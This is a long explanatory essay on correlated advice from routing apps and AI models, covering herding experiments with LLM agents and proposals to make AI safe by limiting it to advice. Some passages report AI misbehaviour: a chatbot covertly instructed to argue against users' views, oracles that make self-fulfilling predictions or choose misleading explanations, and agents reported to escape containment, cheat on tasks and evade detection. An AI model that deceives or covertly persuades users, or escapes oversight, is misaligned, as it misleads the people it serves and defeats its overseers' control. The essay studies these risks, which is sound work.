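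Beforehand, 66 people had answered a questionnaire about an imaginary 20-minute commute. To keep traffic out of residential areas, half said they would give up at most two minutes, 42 percent five and 6 percent eight. When the researchers told them that 90 percent of other drivers had agreed, the share willing to give up eight minutes rose to 15 percent. A payment of one euro raised it to 33 percent, slightly more than points worth two euros did.

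People were much less willing to take the slower route on the road, where they accepted it about half the time. Even when it lengthened the trip by no more than a tenth, they accepted it only 57 percent of the time to spare a neighbourhood and 60 percent to avoid a school. Drivers over 50 accepted longer delays than younger drivers, and people with university degrees accepted shorter delays than people without them.

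Rates like these would not be enough on the two roads. To hold the street at 700 cars, at least 3,300 of the 4,000 drivers, or 82.5 percent, have to follow the advice. If 47 percent follow it, as in Helsinki, the other 2,120 drivers take whichever road is quicker and fill the street until it has 1,000 cars again. The residents would see no change, and the drivers who cooperated would only have made room on the street for others. The result is better if some of those who refuse do so out of habit and stay on the motorway anyway.

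Lost time may not be the main reason drivers refuse a suggested route. Vosough and Roncoli describe an earlier field study in which 42 percent of drivers followed advice to switch when the two routes differed little in travel time, and 39 percent did when they differed a lot. In another study, only 3 of the 13 drivers who turned down the suggested route blamed a long delay. These numbers are small, but drivers may be refusing for reasons a city could address, such as not knowing the road.

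Payment would probably persuade more drivers, although Vosough and Roncoli did not test it on real trips. They warn that payment can also make driving more attractive to people who now travel some other way. A city that paid people to take the motorway could end up with more cars on both roads.

### Steering drivers without asking them

Google's experiment avoided the problem of persuading drivers by choosing detours too short to matter to most of them. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) explored how far an adviser could steer travellers by exploiting what they don't know. They used the road network from Braess's paradox, in which a new link attracts every driver and makes all of them slower.

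The travellers in their simulation were 100 to 900 simple learning programs. Each program keeps a table with a row for every signal that the adviser can send and a column for each of three routes. An entry Q records how good a route has seemed after a given signal. When a trip ends, the program updates the entry:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (r − Q)

The reward r is the negative of the travel time, so a slow trip lowers the entry. The next time the program receives the same signal, it usually takes the route with the highest entry in that row.

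The adviser can see every program's table, and its goal is to get the programs to stop using the link. Suppose one program rates the link at −1.5 after signal A and −1.9 after signal B, and would take it in both cases. The trip will last 2 units of time, so r is −2. The program's rating will then fall by 0.05 after signal A but by only 0.01 after signal B, so the adviser sends A. Repeated many times, this teaches the programs to avoid the link. Carissimo and colleagues say this amounts to "tricking" the programs into rating the link lower than it deserves.

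The adviser brought traffic close to the system optimum, even with hundreds of programs. It did better when it had more signals, up to 93 in the largest tests, while random signals gave worse results than none. The researchers also proved that giving an adviser an extra signal never reduces its power to steer, meaning the set of choices it can bring about.

Human drivers are much harder to steer, since nobody can look up their beliefs in a table and they don't all learn by the same rule. Carissimo and colleagues present the model as a thought experiment about self-driving vehicles. They also cite a theoretical result that in a large network where every driver is fully informed and considers only her own travel time, recommendations cannot move traffic away from the user equilibrium. An adviser that wants a different outcome needs drivers who are willing to give up some time or who lack some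 information.

This makes it harder to justify steering travellers by pointing to the results. In the simulation, the adviser makes the average traveller better off by misleading travellers. Its designers also chose the system optimum as the target, and they could have chosen a different one.

### Who could decide for a city

Routing software can minimise total travel time or pursue another goal, but someone has to choose the goal because the mathematics doesn't determine it. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) describes a "social planner" who assigns a route to every vehicle, and it lets the planner choose what to minimise. *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic Trip Equity* (2025) makes fairness between travellers the goal.

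Arora and Kreidieh compare their idea to airspace management. In the United States, a federal agency directs air traffic, and pilots know who is instructing them and are legally required to comply. Google has no such mandate, and its drivers did not necessarily know that anyone was managing traffic. The comparison supports coordinating routes, but it also suggests that a public body should be in charge.

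Letting a public body set the goal would not be simple either, because authorities disagree with one another, as Leonia, its neighbours and the state did over the street closures. An app that followed the authorities' wishes would have had to satisfy all of them. A regional or state authority is better placed to weigh quiet streets in one town against quiet streets in another, though it may care less about a single street.

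France has tried to influence what the apps show without choosing anyone's route. A decree of August 2022 obliged them to display the environmental impact of each trip and to offer an option 20 kilometres an hour slower on motorways, which drivers would have been free to ignore. The country's highest administrative court annulled the decree a year later at the request of Coyote, a French company with its own driving app (Pujol, 2026, *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*).

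Cities could also work with the companies voluntarily, as Amsterdam and Helsinki did with TomTom. A city might ask a company to make its app less likely to send drivers past a school at the start and end of the school day, and publish the request so that residents and drivers could object. The company would not have to hand over its code or data. Bayen told SFGate that city officials could use Google's findings to reduce congestion on a larger scale. For now, they would need Google's agreement to do this through Google Maps, and Google could change the goal again without telling them.

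## What happens when many people consult the same AI model

Correlated advice means similar recommendations given to many people because they consult the same or similar systems. Routing apps have always produced it, and AI models that answer questions on any subject could extend it to choices such as where to eat, which course to take or which shares to buy. Google can see the traffic on the roads it recommends, but a chatbot's developer may not know how many people act on the same answer.

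Correlated advice can be good. If 10,000 people ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, they should all get the same correct answer. Correlated advice becomes a problem when an option gets worse as more people choose it, as a road does, or when the shared answer is wrong and everyone makes the same mistake at once.

Who makes the final choice also matters. People who receive similar recommendations can still ignore them, and their different habits and doubts make their choices more varied. An AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, may book a table or place an order itself, in which case it is no longer just advising and the person has no chance to refuse. Most of the experiments on correlated choices use agents, so they show what could happen if everyone followed the recommendations.

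### How a small correlation produces large swings

The earlier estimate that about 600 of 1,000 drivers would follow a recommendation, give or take 30, assumed that they decide independently. The total becomes much less regular when their choices are correlated. For n people who each choose an option with probability p, the variance of the number who choose it is

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

ρ is the correlation between any two people's choices, which is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of cars typically differs from its average. It rises from 15 cars when ρ is 0 to 156 when ρ is only 0.1. Someone watching two of these drivers would hardly notice the change, because the two would make different choices 43 percent of the time, down from 48 percent.

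A larger crowd doesn't smooth out these swings. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross and So, 2026) describes what remains as a floor of risk that nobody can diversify away. Ross and So simulated a financial market with AI traders and found that the most capable models acted significantly alike, and more so as capability rose.

### Fifty AI commuters and two roads

The experiment closest to the traffic case comes from Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. In their game, N commuters choose between two identical roads every day. A road with n commuters takes

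20 + 80n/N minutes

If the commuters split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes. If they all choose the same road, it takes 100.

The researchers ran the game with 50 agents, each a separate call to the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Each agent received the rules, its own road and travel time for the previous five days, and a message that went to all the agents. The researchers also told every agent to consider how others might react to the same information. They tested four messages, each in ten runs of 60 rounds.

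| Message to all agents | Average trip (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 71 | Swung back and forth less widely |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Stayed close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others would follow it | 95 | About 96 percent stayed on one road |

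In one group that received no message, 21 agents began on one road and 29 on the other. A day later the numbers had reversed. Everyone on the slower road then switched, but only two agents on the other road did, so 48 of the 50 ended up on the same road. Drivers reacting to a forecast can produce similar swings, but these agents had only their own past trips to guide them.

The warning led most agents to avoid the recommended road, apparently because they expected everyone else to take it, so it stayed nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have needed only 26.4, so the result was far from a user equilibrium. Ezaki and his co-authors ran the ten groups to round 100, and none escaped this pattern.

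Warning only some of the agents worked much better. When agents saw the previous day's travel times, about 70 percent chose the less crowded road, and when they saw the warning, about 4 percent did. If 30 percent of the agents get the warning and the rest get the times, the expected share on that road is

0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 4 ≈ 50 percent

In groups of 20, the average trip took 65 minutes when five agents got the warning, 71 when none did, and 95 when all did. So an adviser can spread people out by telling them different things, as Alexandre Bayen proposed for routing apps, but it has to know how they will respond.

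### People in the same game

The researchers then recruited 240 people, who played in twelve groups of 20 and earned more if their own trips were short. Six groups saw the travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions, roughly the same as if people had chosen routes by flipping a coin. Groups of 20 GPT agents took 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

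People did better as a group because they made different choices. Among those who saw the warning, 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected everyone else to switch. Only 11 of 120 people took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups, all with the tip and the warning. They knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

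| Agents among 20 players | Average trip, everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, but with 15 agents there were too few people to balance the roads. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents' trips last 80 minutes and the people's last 40, very close to the observed times. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) finds a similar threshold in theory. On a network with two routes, travellers who copy the crowd don't worsen total travel time until they outnumber those who choose for themselves.

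The people adapted without knowing who they were playing against. Those with five AI agents in their group guessed on average that 63 percent of the players were AI, and those with 15 guessed 69 percent. They may simply have noticed which road was quick and stayed on it.

The warning also lengthened the average trip for other models, by about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they did not get stuck on one road. With the warning, letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered cut its average trip from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even with the tip alone, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

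The game is much simpler than a city, with two identical roads and a result every round. The instruction to think about other drivers may have encouraged the agents to outguess one another. No group combined agents from different companies. Real roads or markets probably would, and the experiment cannot show how much that mixture would help. People and agents can also be compared only loosely, since the people played at other times and for money.

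### Bars, letters and songs

The El Farol problem is a related puzzle, named after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. Everyone decides separately whether to go, and any rule that everyone follows defeats itself. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents shared a resource with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent.

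Random choice would have done better than either. If three agents compete for one place and each goes with a probability of one third, at least two turn up 26 percent of the time. If four agents compete for two places and each flips a coin, more than two turn up 31 percent of the time. The comparison between large and small models is weak, because Mori and Johnson did not hold all the other settings constant across their 43 runs. Several of the models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, were also old by the time the study came out.

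Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked what a better model is worth when competitors have it too. Their agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side won. Suppose agents with a weaker model lean towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and agents with a stronger model spot this and pick the opposite side with probability q. The stronger model stops helping once its share of the agents reaches

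f\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

When ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, f\* is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. If more than a quarter of the agents have the stronger model, they create the crowding themselves and lose unless they find a way to split up.

Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. A single Pro agent had a small advantage. The advantage disappeared at a share of about 13 percent, between one agent and two, and when six of the 11 agents used Pro, those six did worse than the others. Giving each agent a private random number to break the pattern didn't restore the advantage, apparently because few agents used the number. This was a small pilot with one pair of models, and the single Pro agent's advantage was noisy.

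Larger samples support the idea that copies of a model have trouble making different choices from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, to 301 people and 16 models. When they rewarded partners for giving the same answer, two copies of a model agreed 72 percent of the time and two people agreed 31 percent of the time. When they rewarded different answers, the copies still agreed 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

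Even with no reward for matching, copies of a model agreed 58 percent of the time, while people agreed 14 percent of the time. Advice to individuals probably resembles this condition most, since a chatbot recommending a city for a weekend isn't told to match or avoid its answers to other people. Pairs that included different models agreed 36 percent of the time, which is still more often than people did. Consulting a second company's chatbot would therefore give less of a second opinion than asking another person, at least on questions like these. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and naming a flower is very different from choosing a career.

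In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents influenced one another directly. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers compared the results with Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing the download counts.

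When the agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from what the same model chose independently. On the researchers' measure, this shift was about nine times as large as in the human data when songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. In 15 of 16 human groups, later downloads followed the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did, but the AI groups showed no consistent recovery of this kind. Part of the gap may be because the people listened to songs while the agents read lyrics.

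This is the experiment in which stronger models clearly did better. Among the 13 models, those with higher scores on a general intelligence index herded less, and models that reason before answering herded much less than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human level. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 mini on the two roads. The results for GPT-6 Luna, the greater similarity that Ross and So measured, and the weaker evidence from the bar game all count against the idea that stronger models do better.

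Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Intelligence helps when choosing songs, because a model that can judge songs well has less reason to copy the crowd. When the choice is between two identical roads, the best an agent can do is choose differently from the others, but copies of a very intelligent model may all reason their way to the same road.

### How often people follow a chatbot

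When people make the final choice, the effect of correlated advice depends on how many people ask for it and how many follow it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent of 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12 percent never did. The sample is small and contains mostly frequent users of AI.

The highest estimate of how many people follow AI advice comes from a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had participants discuss a personal question, such as their health or career, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75 percent of them later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the share was still 60 percent for severe problems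 and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice did not improve people's well-being.

These self-reports, like compliance rates for routing apps, include people who would have done the same thing anyway. Studies that compare decisions with and without advice find much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without discussing it. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

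In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose how to invest a pension before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Those who started far from the recommendation mostly ended far from it. Each extra unit of distance at the start corresponded to about 0.93 extra units at the end. Including reasons with the recommendation made no detectable difference.

In other settings, the reasons given for advice can affect whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Their paper *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* also reports that AI advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded people as much as human advice did, although people rated the human advisers as more trustworthy.

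None of these studies is fully equivalent to the Seoul navigation records, which show what thousands of drivers did on ordinary days. Chatbot companies have the conversations but often cannot see what users do afterwards, whereas routing companies can see where drivers go.

### Personal recommendations that lead to the same places

Simulations suggest that recommendations for restaurants and other venues can add variety to each person's choices while making the choices of the whole group less varied. *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) based its simulations on records of visits to venues in New York and Tokyo from the location service Foursquare. For each trip, a simulated person either followed a recommendation for a nearby venue of the right kind or chose without help, usually by returning to a familiar place or trying a new one in a busy area. The recommendation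 software was retrained every week on the simulated visits, which its earlier recommendations had influenced.

The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all venues get the same number of visits and approaches 1 if one venue gets nearly all of them. In New York, when people followed every recommendation from the method with the strongest effect, the average person spread their visits more evenly, and their coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09. But the coefficient for the whole city rose from under 0.5 to 0.7. According to Datta, the most popular tenth of venues then drew 57 percent of visits to places new to the visitor, compared with a third in the original data.

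Someone who tries six new restaurants in a month on an app's recommendation would correctly feel that it had broadened her tastes, but she couldn't tell that thousands of others had received the same six names. Whether recommendations concentrate visits depends on the method. One that recommends venues similar to those a person already knows made visits slightly less concentrated across the city.

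This simulation didn't limit how many visitors a restaurant could take. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) added a weekly limit for each venue in simulations of Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco. Once a venue was full, the software stopped recommending it until the next week. This prevented overcrowding at popular venues, but with all four methods the software used, at least a fifth of food venues still lost all their visits from the simulated residents over about three years. More than half of this loss came from retraining, because a venue without recent visits dropped out of the recommendations.

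The most accurate method also reduced mixing between income groups by 15 to 21 percent. A simple change that moved less popular venues up the list more than halved the number of venues that disappeared, but made the recommendations modestly less accurate. The simulation included only a few thousand residents per city, so a venue that "disappeared" might keep other customers in reality.

These are conventional recommendation methods, not chatbots, but the two are converging. In March 2026 Google launched Ask Maps, which answers questions about places in conversation. Datta reports an early, limited test in which Ask Maps usually named three to eight businesses. People's choices can vary less when the list is shorter.

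### Changing opinions on purpose

A company could also use its model's advice to push people in a direction it chooses. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But participants in such experiments have agreed to talk about politics, and chatbot users seldom start political conversations.

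In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

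The hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On that question alone, the effect of the hidden arguments is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It was detectable on a more sensitive index of three questions, where it was about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

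The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Forty percent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic questions. The rarity of mentions explains only part of the difference, because people who did see the arguments changed their views far less than those in the open conversation. A typical hidden mention was also short, with 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open chat.

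Users partly noticed, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. This reaction limits a chatbot company's discretion much as slow routes limit a routing company's. Velez and colleagues also point out that outsiders can look for hidden persuasion by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change.

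The test may understate what a determined company could do, since the researchers gave the model a restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade. But it may overstate the effect in a real election, because few Americans have firm views on basic income. If a company moved just 1 percent of all voters from one side to the other, the margin would change by two points, enough to decide a close vote.

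### How far the comparison with traffic holds

Traffic is a good guide to what happens when many people get the same advice about something scarce. Restaurant tables, rental flats and places on a course are like road space, because each person who takes some leaves less for others. An AI model can therefore turn an excellent suggestion into a bad one by giving it to everyone. A political opinion doesn't become slower or more expensive when more people hold it, so nothing pushes later followers towards a different one. The same is true of most advice about cooking, sleep or grammar.

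Jobs are scarce too, but in hiring, the correlated choices may be the employers'. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms using AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's software can examine either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the firms use different documents, 73 percent of the people they hire are highly productive. If both use the same one, the figure is 69 percent, because both firms make the same mistakes. For example, if both examine CVs, an applicant whose CV undersells her would lose both jobs.

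Unlike most roads, shares in a financial market become more expensive when many people want them, which should discourage some buyers. This works less well if the buyers' programs share a mistake. Ross and So found that having more AI traders reduced risk in their simulated market when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but that their similarity became a liability when they all received the same misinformation. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that reliance on one underlying model could encourage herding. Ballestero and colleagues cite field evidence that generative AI has already made choices in cryptocurrency trading more alike.

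Feedback is much faster on the road than in most other areas. A routing app can detect a new jam within minutes and change its advice, but if a chatbot persuades thousands of students to train for the same profession, they may not find out that it is overcrowded until they graduate. Fast feedback alone is not enough to correct overcrowding, however. The agents on the two roads saw the result of their choice every round, and most of them repeated it.

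People also want more varied things from a chatbot than from a routing app. Nearly all drivers want to arrive soon, so the same shortcut can be best for many of them. Two people who ask a chatbot where to live may have different priorities, such as schools, rent or living near a sick parent, and good advice would send them to different places. This should make correlated advice less common outside traffic, if the model takes these differences into account.

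Personalisation doesn't guarantee that users will receive different recommendations. The commuters in the two-road game had different histories and degrees of impatience, and the agents that recommended songs had individual ages and musical tastes, yet members of both groups made similar choices. The simulated diners in New York received recommendations based on their own visits and still ended up in the same restaurants. Ballestero and colleagues found that giving models the characteristics of real people reduced agreement, so personal details help, though they may not be enough. A company would have to compare different users' recommendations to know whether they differ.

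The harm would often be harder to see than traffic. Residents of a shortcut street can count the cars, even if they can't tell which drivers used an app. If a chatbot never mentions a restaurant, the owner notices only a lack of customers, which could have many causes. A rejected applicant doesn't know that the same model screened her out elsewhere.

The people harmed can also differ. Traffic on a shortcut street mainly harms its residents. In the mixed groups on the two roads, the agents had the long trips, while the people who chose for themselves got home early. If agents made such choices in real life, the people who had delegated to them would have the long trips. They could dismiss their agents, but only if they found out that others were getting home in little more than half the time.

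## Whether an AI system is safe because it only gives advice

Some people who worry about powerful AI have proposed making it safe by limiting it to advice. The system would work out a plan, and a person would decide whether to carry it out. One of the best-known versions is modeled on Google Maps, so the history of routing apps is unusually direct evidence about whether the proposal would work.

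### Tools, oracles and the Scientist AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part in which he accuses the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first use data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and other actions that score well.

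Google Maps scores each possible route and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings or drive another way. Karnofsky argued that the software has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to get the user to do anything. He thought that a tool with general intelligence could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. He also expected that advanced AI could work as a tool, since practically all existing software could.

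An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in 2012. Karnofsky objected that they assumed a confined agent with goals its keepers would have to contain, while the tool he proposed would have no goals.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later proposed a more detailed design. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Given a question and a possible answer, it would return the probability that the answer is true. They argue that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, means of acting on the world and goals. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very limited means of acting and have no goals. In June 2025 Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero in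 Montreal to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

Bengio and his co-authors count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. By that standard, Google Maps is partly goal-directed. Estimating how long a street will take is pure prediction, but ranking routes requires a preference, which in routing apps comes from the company. The Seoul navigation service, for example, counts each second on a local road as 1.55 seconds.

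### The premise that traffic weakens

These proposals all rely on some version of the following argument:

1. The system cannot act on the world and can only give advice.
2. A person reviews each recommendation and can refuse it.
3. Therefore the system can do harm only through a human decision.

The argument that an AI system is safe because it only gives advice assumes, without saying so, that people who review a harmful recommendation will notice the harm and refuse. The traffic case weakens that assumption, even though every car on a shortcut street had a driver who decided to turn into it.

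In the example with a motorway and a town street, the first drivers to get the app save 20 minutes by taking the street. Suppose one of them also considers the residents, and her car does them as much harm as ten lost minutes. Shared among 100 households, that is six seconds each, so she could reasonably decide that the detour is worth it. After 800 extra cars, each household has lost the equivalent of 80 minutes, a total that nobody reviewed even though each driver's decision about her own trip was sound.

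A more intelligent reviewer might make the same mistake. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will do harm and block it if the probability is too high. Suppose the chance that an ambulance gets stuck on the street in a rush hour rises steadily from 1 percent with 200 cars to 9 percent with 1,000. Each extra car adds 0.01 percentage points, so a guardrail that blocks any recommendation adding more than 0.1 points would approve sending each of the 800 extra cars. It would catch the problem only if it were asked to assess all the recommendations together.

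*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a similar danger in the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. Suppose its designers are confident that no five-bit message, which allows 32 different answers, can do harm. If they want a ten-bit answer, they might ask two oracles for five bits each. This is unsafe unless they can check and reward the first answer before running the second oracle, because two messages that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke were worried about oracles that collude. Routing apps produce a harmful combination without collusion, from advice as simple as "turn right".

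A defender of advice-only AI could repair the argument by requiring a second review of the combined effect of all the recommendations. That is reasonable, but it makes the proposal much less simple, because the person who receives the advice can't do this review. Someone else would need the data to do it and the authority to act on the result.

### Whether people can check a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, doubted that a powerful tool would be as simple as Karnofsky made it sound. He had argued earlier that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and where to look for answers. Karnofsky found this vague, and pointed out that ordinary software runs powerful searches and still leaves the decision to the user.

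In his reply to the 2012 critique, Yudkowsky wrote that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into mathematics. Google Maps can explain a route by drawing a line on a map. A much more capable system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. If its designers told it to choose explanations that people understand, it would have to model its users and choose what to tell them based on how it would affect their beliefs. If they told it to choose explanations that lead to good results, it might pick a false explanation that got people to do what it had rated best.

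Karnofsky answered part of this by arguing that if programmers can separate the step that scores actions from the step that reports them, the report doesn't have to maximise anything. That is convincing for a list of three routes, but less so for a plan that took billions of calculations, because a report on that plan has to leave nearly everything out and can mislead by omission even if nobody intends it to.

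The two sides were closer than this suggests. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one critic of the tool idea wrote that the math for a safe tool is not much easier to get right than the math for a safe agent, but that he didn't mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential".

### Predictions that change what they predict

Karnofsky also addressed the objection that a tool might do dangerous things to gather data. He replied that a tool treats its data set as fixed, and that if more data would help, it can explain why to the user. Google Maps doesn't fit this description well, because many of the drivers who supply its data are following its earlier recommendations, so its output keeps changing the data. If Alex Rosenblat is right that apps have occasionally sent people on slower routes to gather data without telling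 them, the apps have also been less open than Karnofsky expected.

Any adviser with many listeners can change what it is trying to predict. Bengio and his co-authors give the example of an election forecast that influences the result. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if announced, so even an honest system in effect chooses the outcome by announcing one of them. A system rewarded for long-term accuracy might also give answers that make the world easier to predict.

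Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with an experiment on 26 imaginary companies. If nobody reads the oracle's prediction, a company makes a profit of b. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

0.7b + 0.6o

where o is the predicted profit. For a company with a b of 6, a published prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so it is wrong. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would look for a number that makes itself true:

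o = 0.7b + 0.6o, so o = 1.75b

The oracle would predict the company's profit as 10.5 and be exactly right, but only because the oracle had raised the profit by 75 percent.

Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle. On rare occasions chosen at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. On all other occasions people see the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. The reward is

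R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. F is the true value, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle's answer, o, is the value it expects for F. Because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, influencing readers can't increase its reward, and its best prediction for the company is 6. A small neural network trained this way learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its prediction, but the predictions it published were still wrong.

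Bengio and his co-authors build the same idea into the question by asking the Scientist AI what would happen if its answer had no influence. A second copy could then estimate whether revealing the answer would do harm. Predictions that leave out the answer's influence are especially useful as warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

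This remedy could make traffic forecasts less accurate. A counterfactual oracle would predict 19 minutes for the town street, the time it takes when only 200 drivers know about it. If an app showed that figure to all 4,000 drivers and they all took the street, the forecast would be wrong by more than an hour. A useful traffic forecast has to account for its own effect on drivers, and the counterfactual oracle leaves that effect out.

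The remedy also works less well when people have several advisers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if one oracle's answer stays hidden, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. When millions of people consult similar AI models, hiding one model's forecast may reveal little about what would have happened without any forecasts.

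Counterfactual questions address the influence of an answer, but a system could also acquire hidden goals in training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by never rewarding the system for the consequences of its predictions. They also label most of its training texts as claims that somebody made, so that it doesn't treat them as facts or adopt the writers' goals. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite a guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would encourage that.

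This argument is stronger than Karnofsky's because it explains why the system would lack goals instead of relying on how software usually works. But it specifies what the labelled data must look like without providing a finished method for producing them. It also covers only harm from goals the system has developed itself, not harm from mistakes or misuse. Traffic on a shortcut street can come from accurate travel times and drivers using the app as intended, so the guarantee would not cover it either.

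### What people can still do about advice

Routing apps have caused harm through accurate advice, wrong maps and goals that companies chose, but there is no sign that the software deceived anyone for reasons of its own. Karnofsky was right on this important point. When Leonia closed its streets, someone changed the map and the recommendations changed with it. An agent trying to get as many cars as possible to the bridge might have treated the closures as an obstacle and looked for a way around them.

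In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. A system that can only recommend a route can't do any of this unless it first persuades a person to help.

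Advice also leaves people time to respond. Drivers turned down routes they disliked, Google corrected false closures, and towns changed their streets and argued about the results in court. These responses were often slow and sometimes failed, but the problem stayed small enough for people to keep trying. People may not get a second attempt if a system can act on its own and do irreversible damage in an afternoon.

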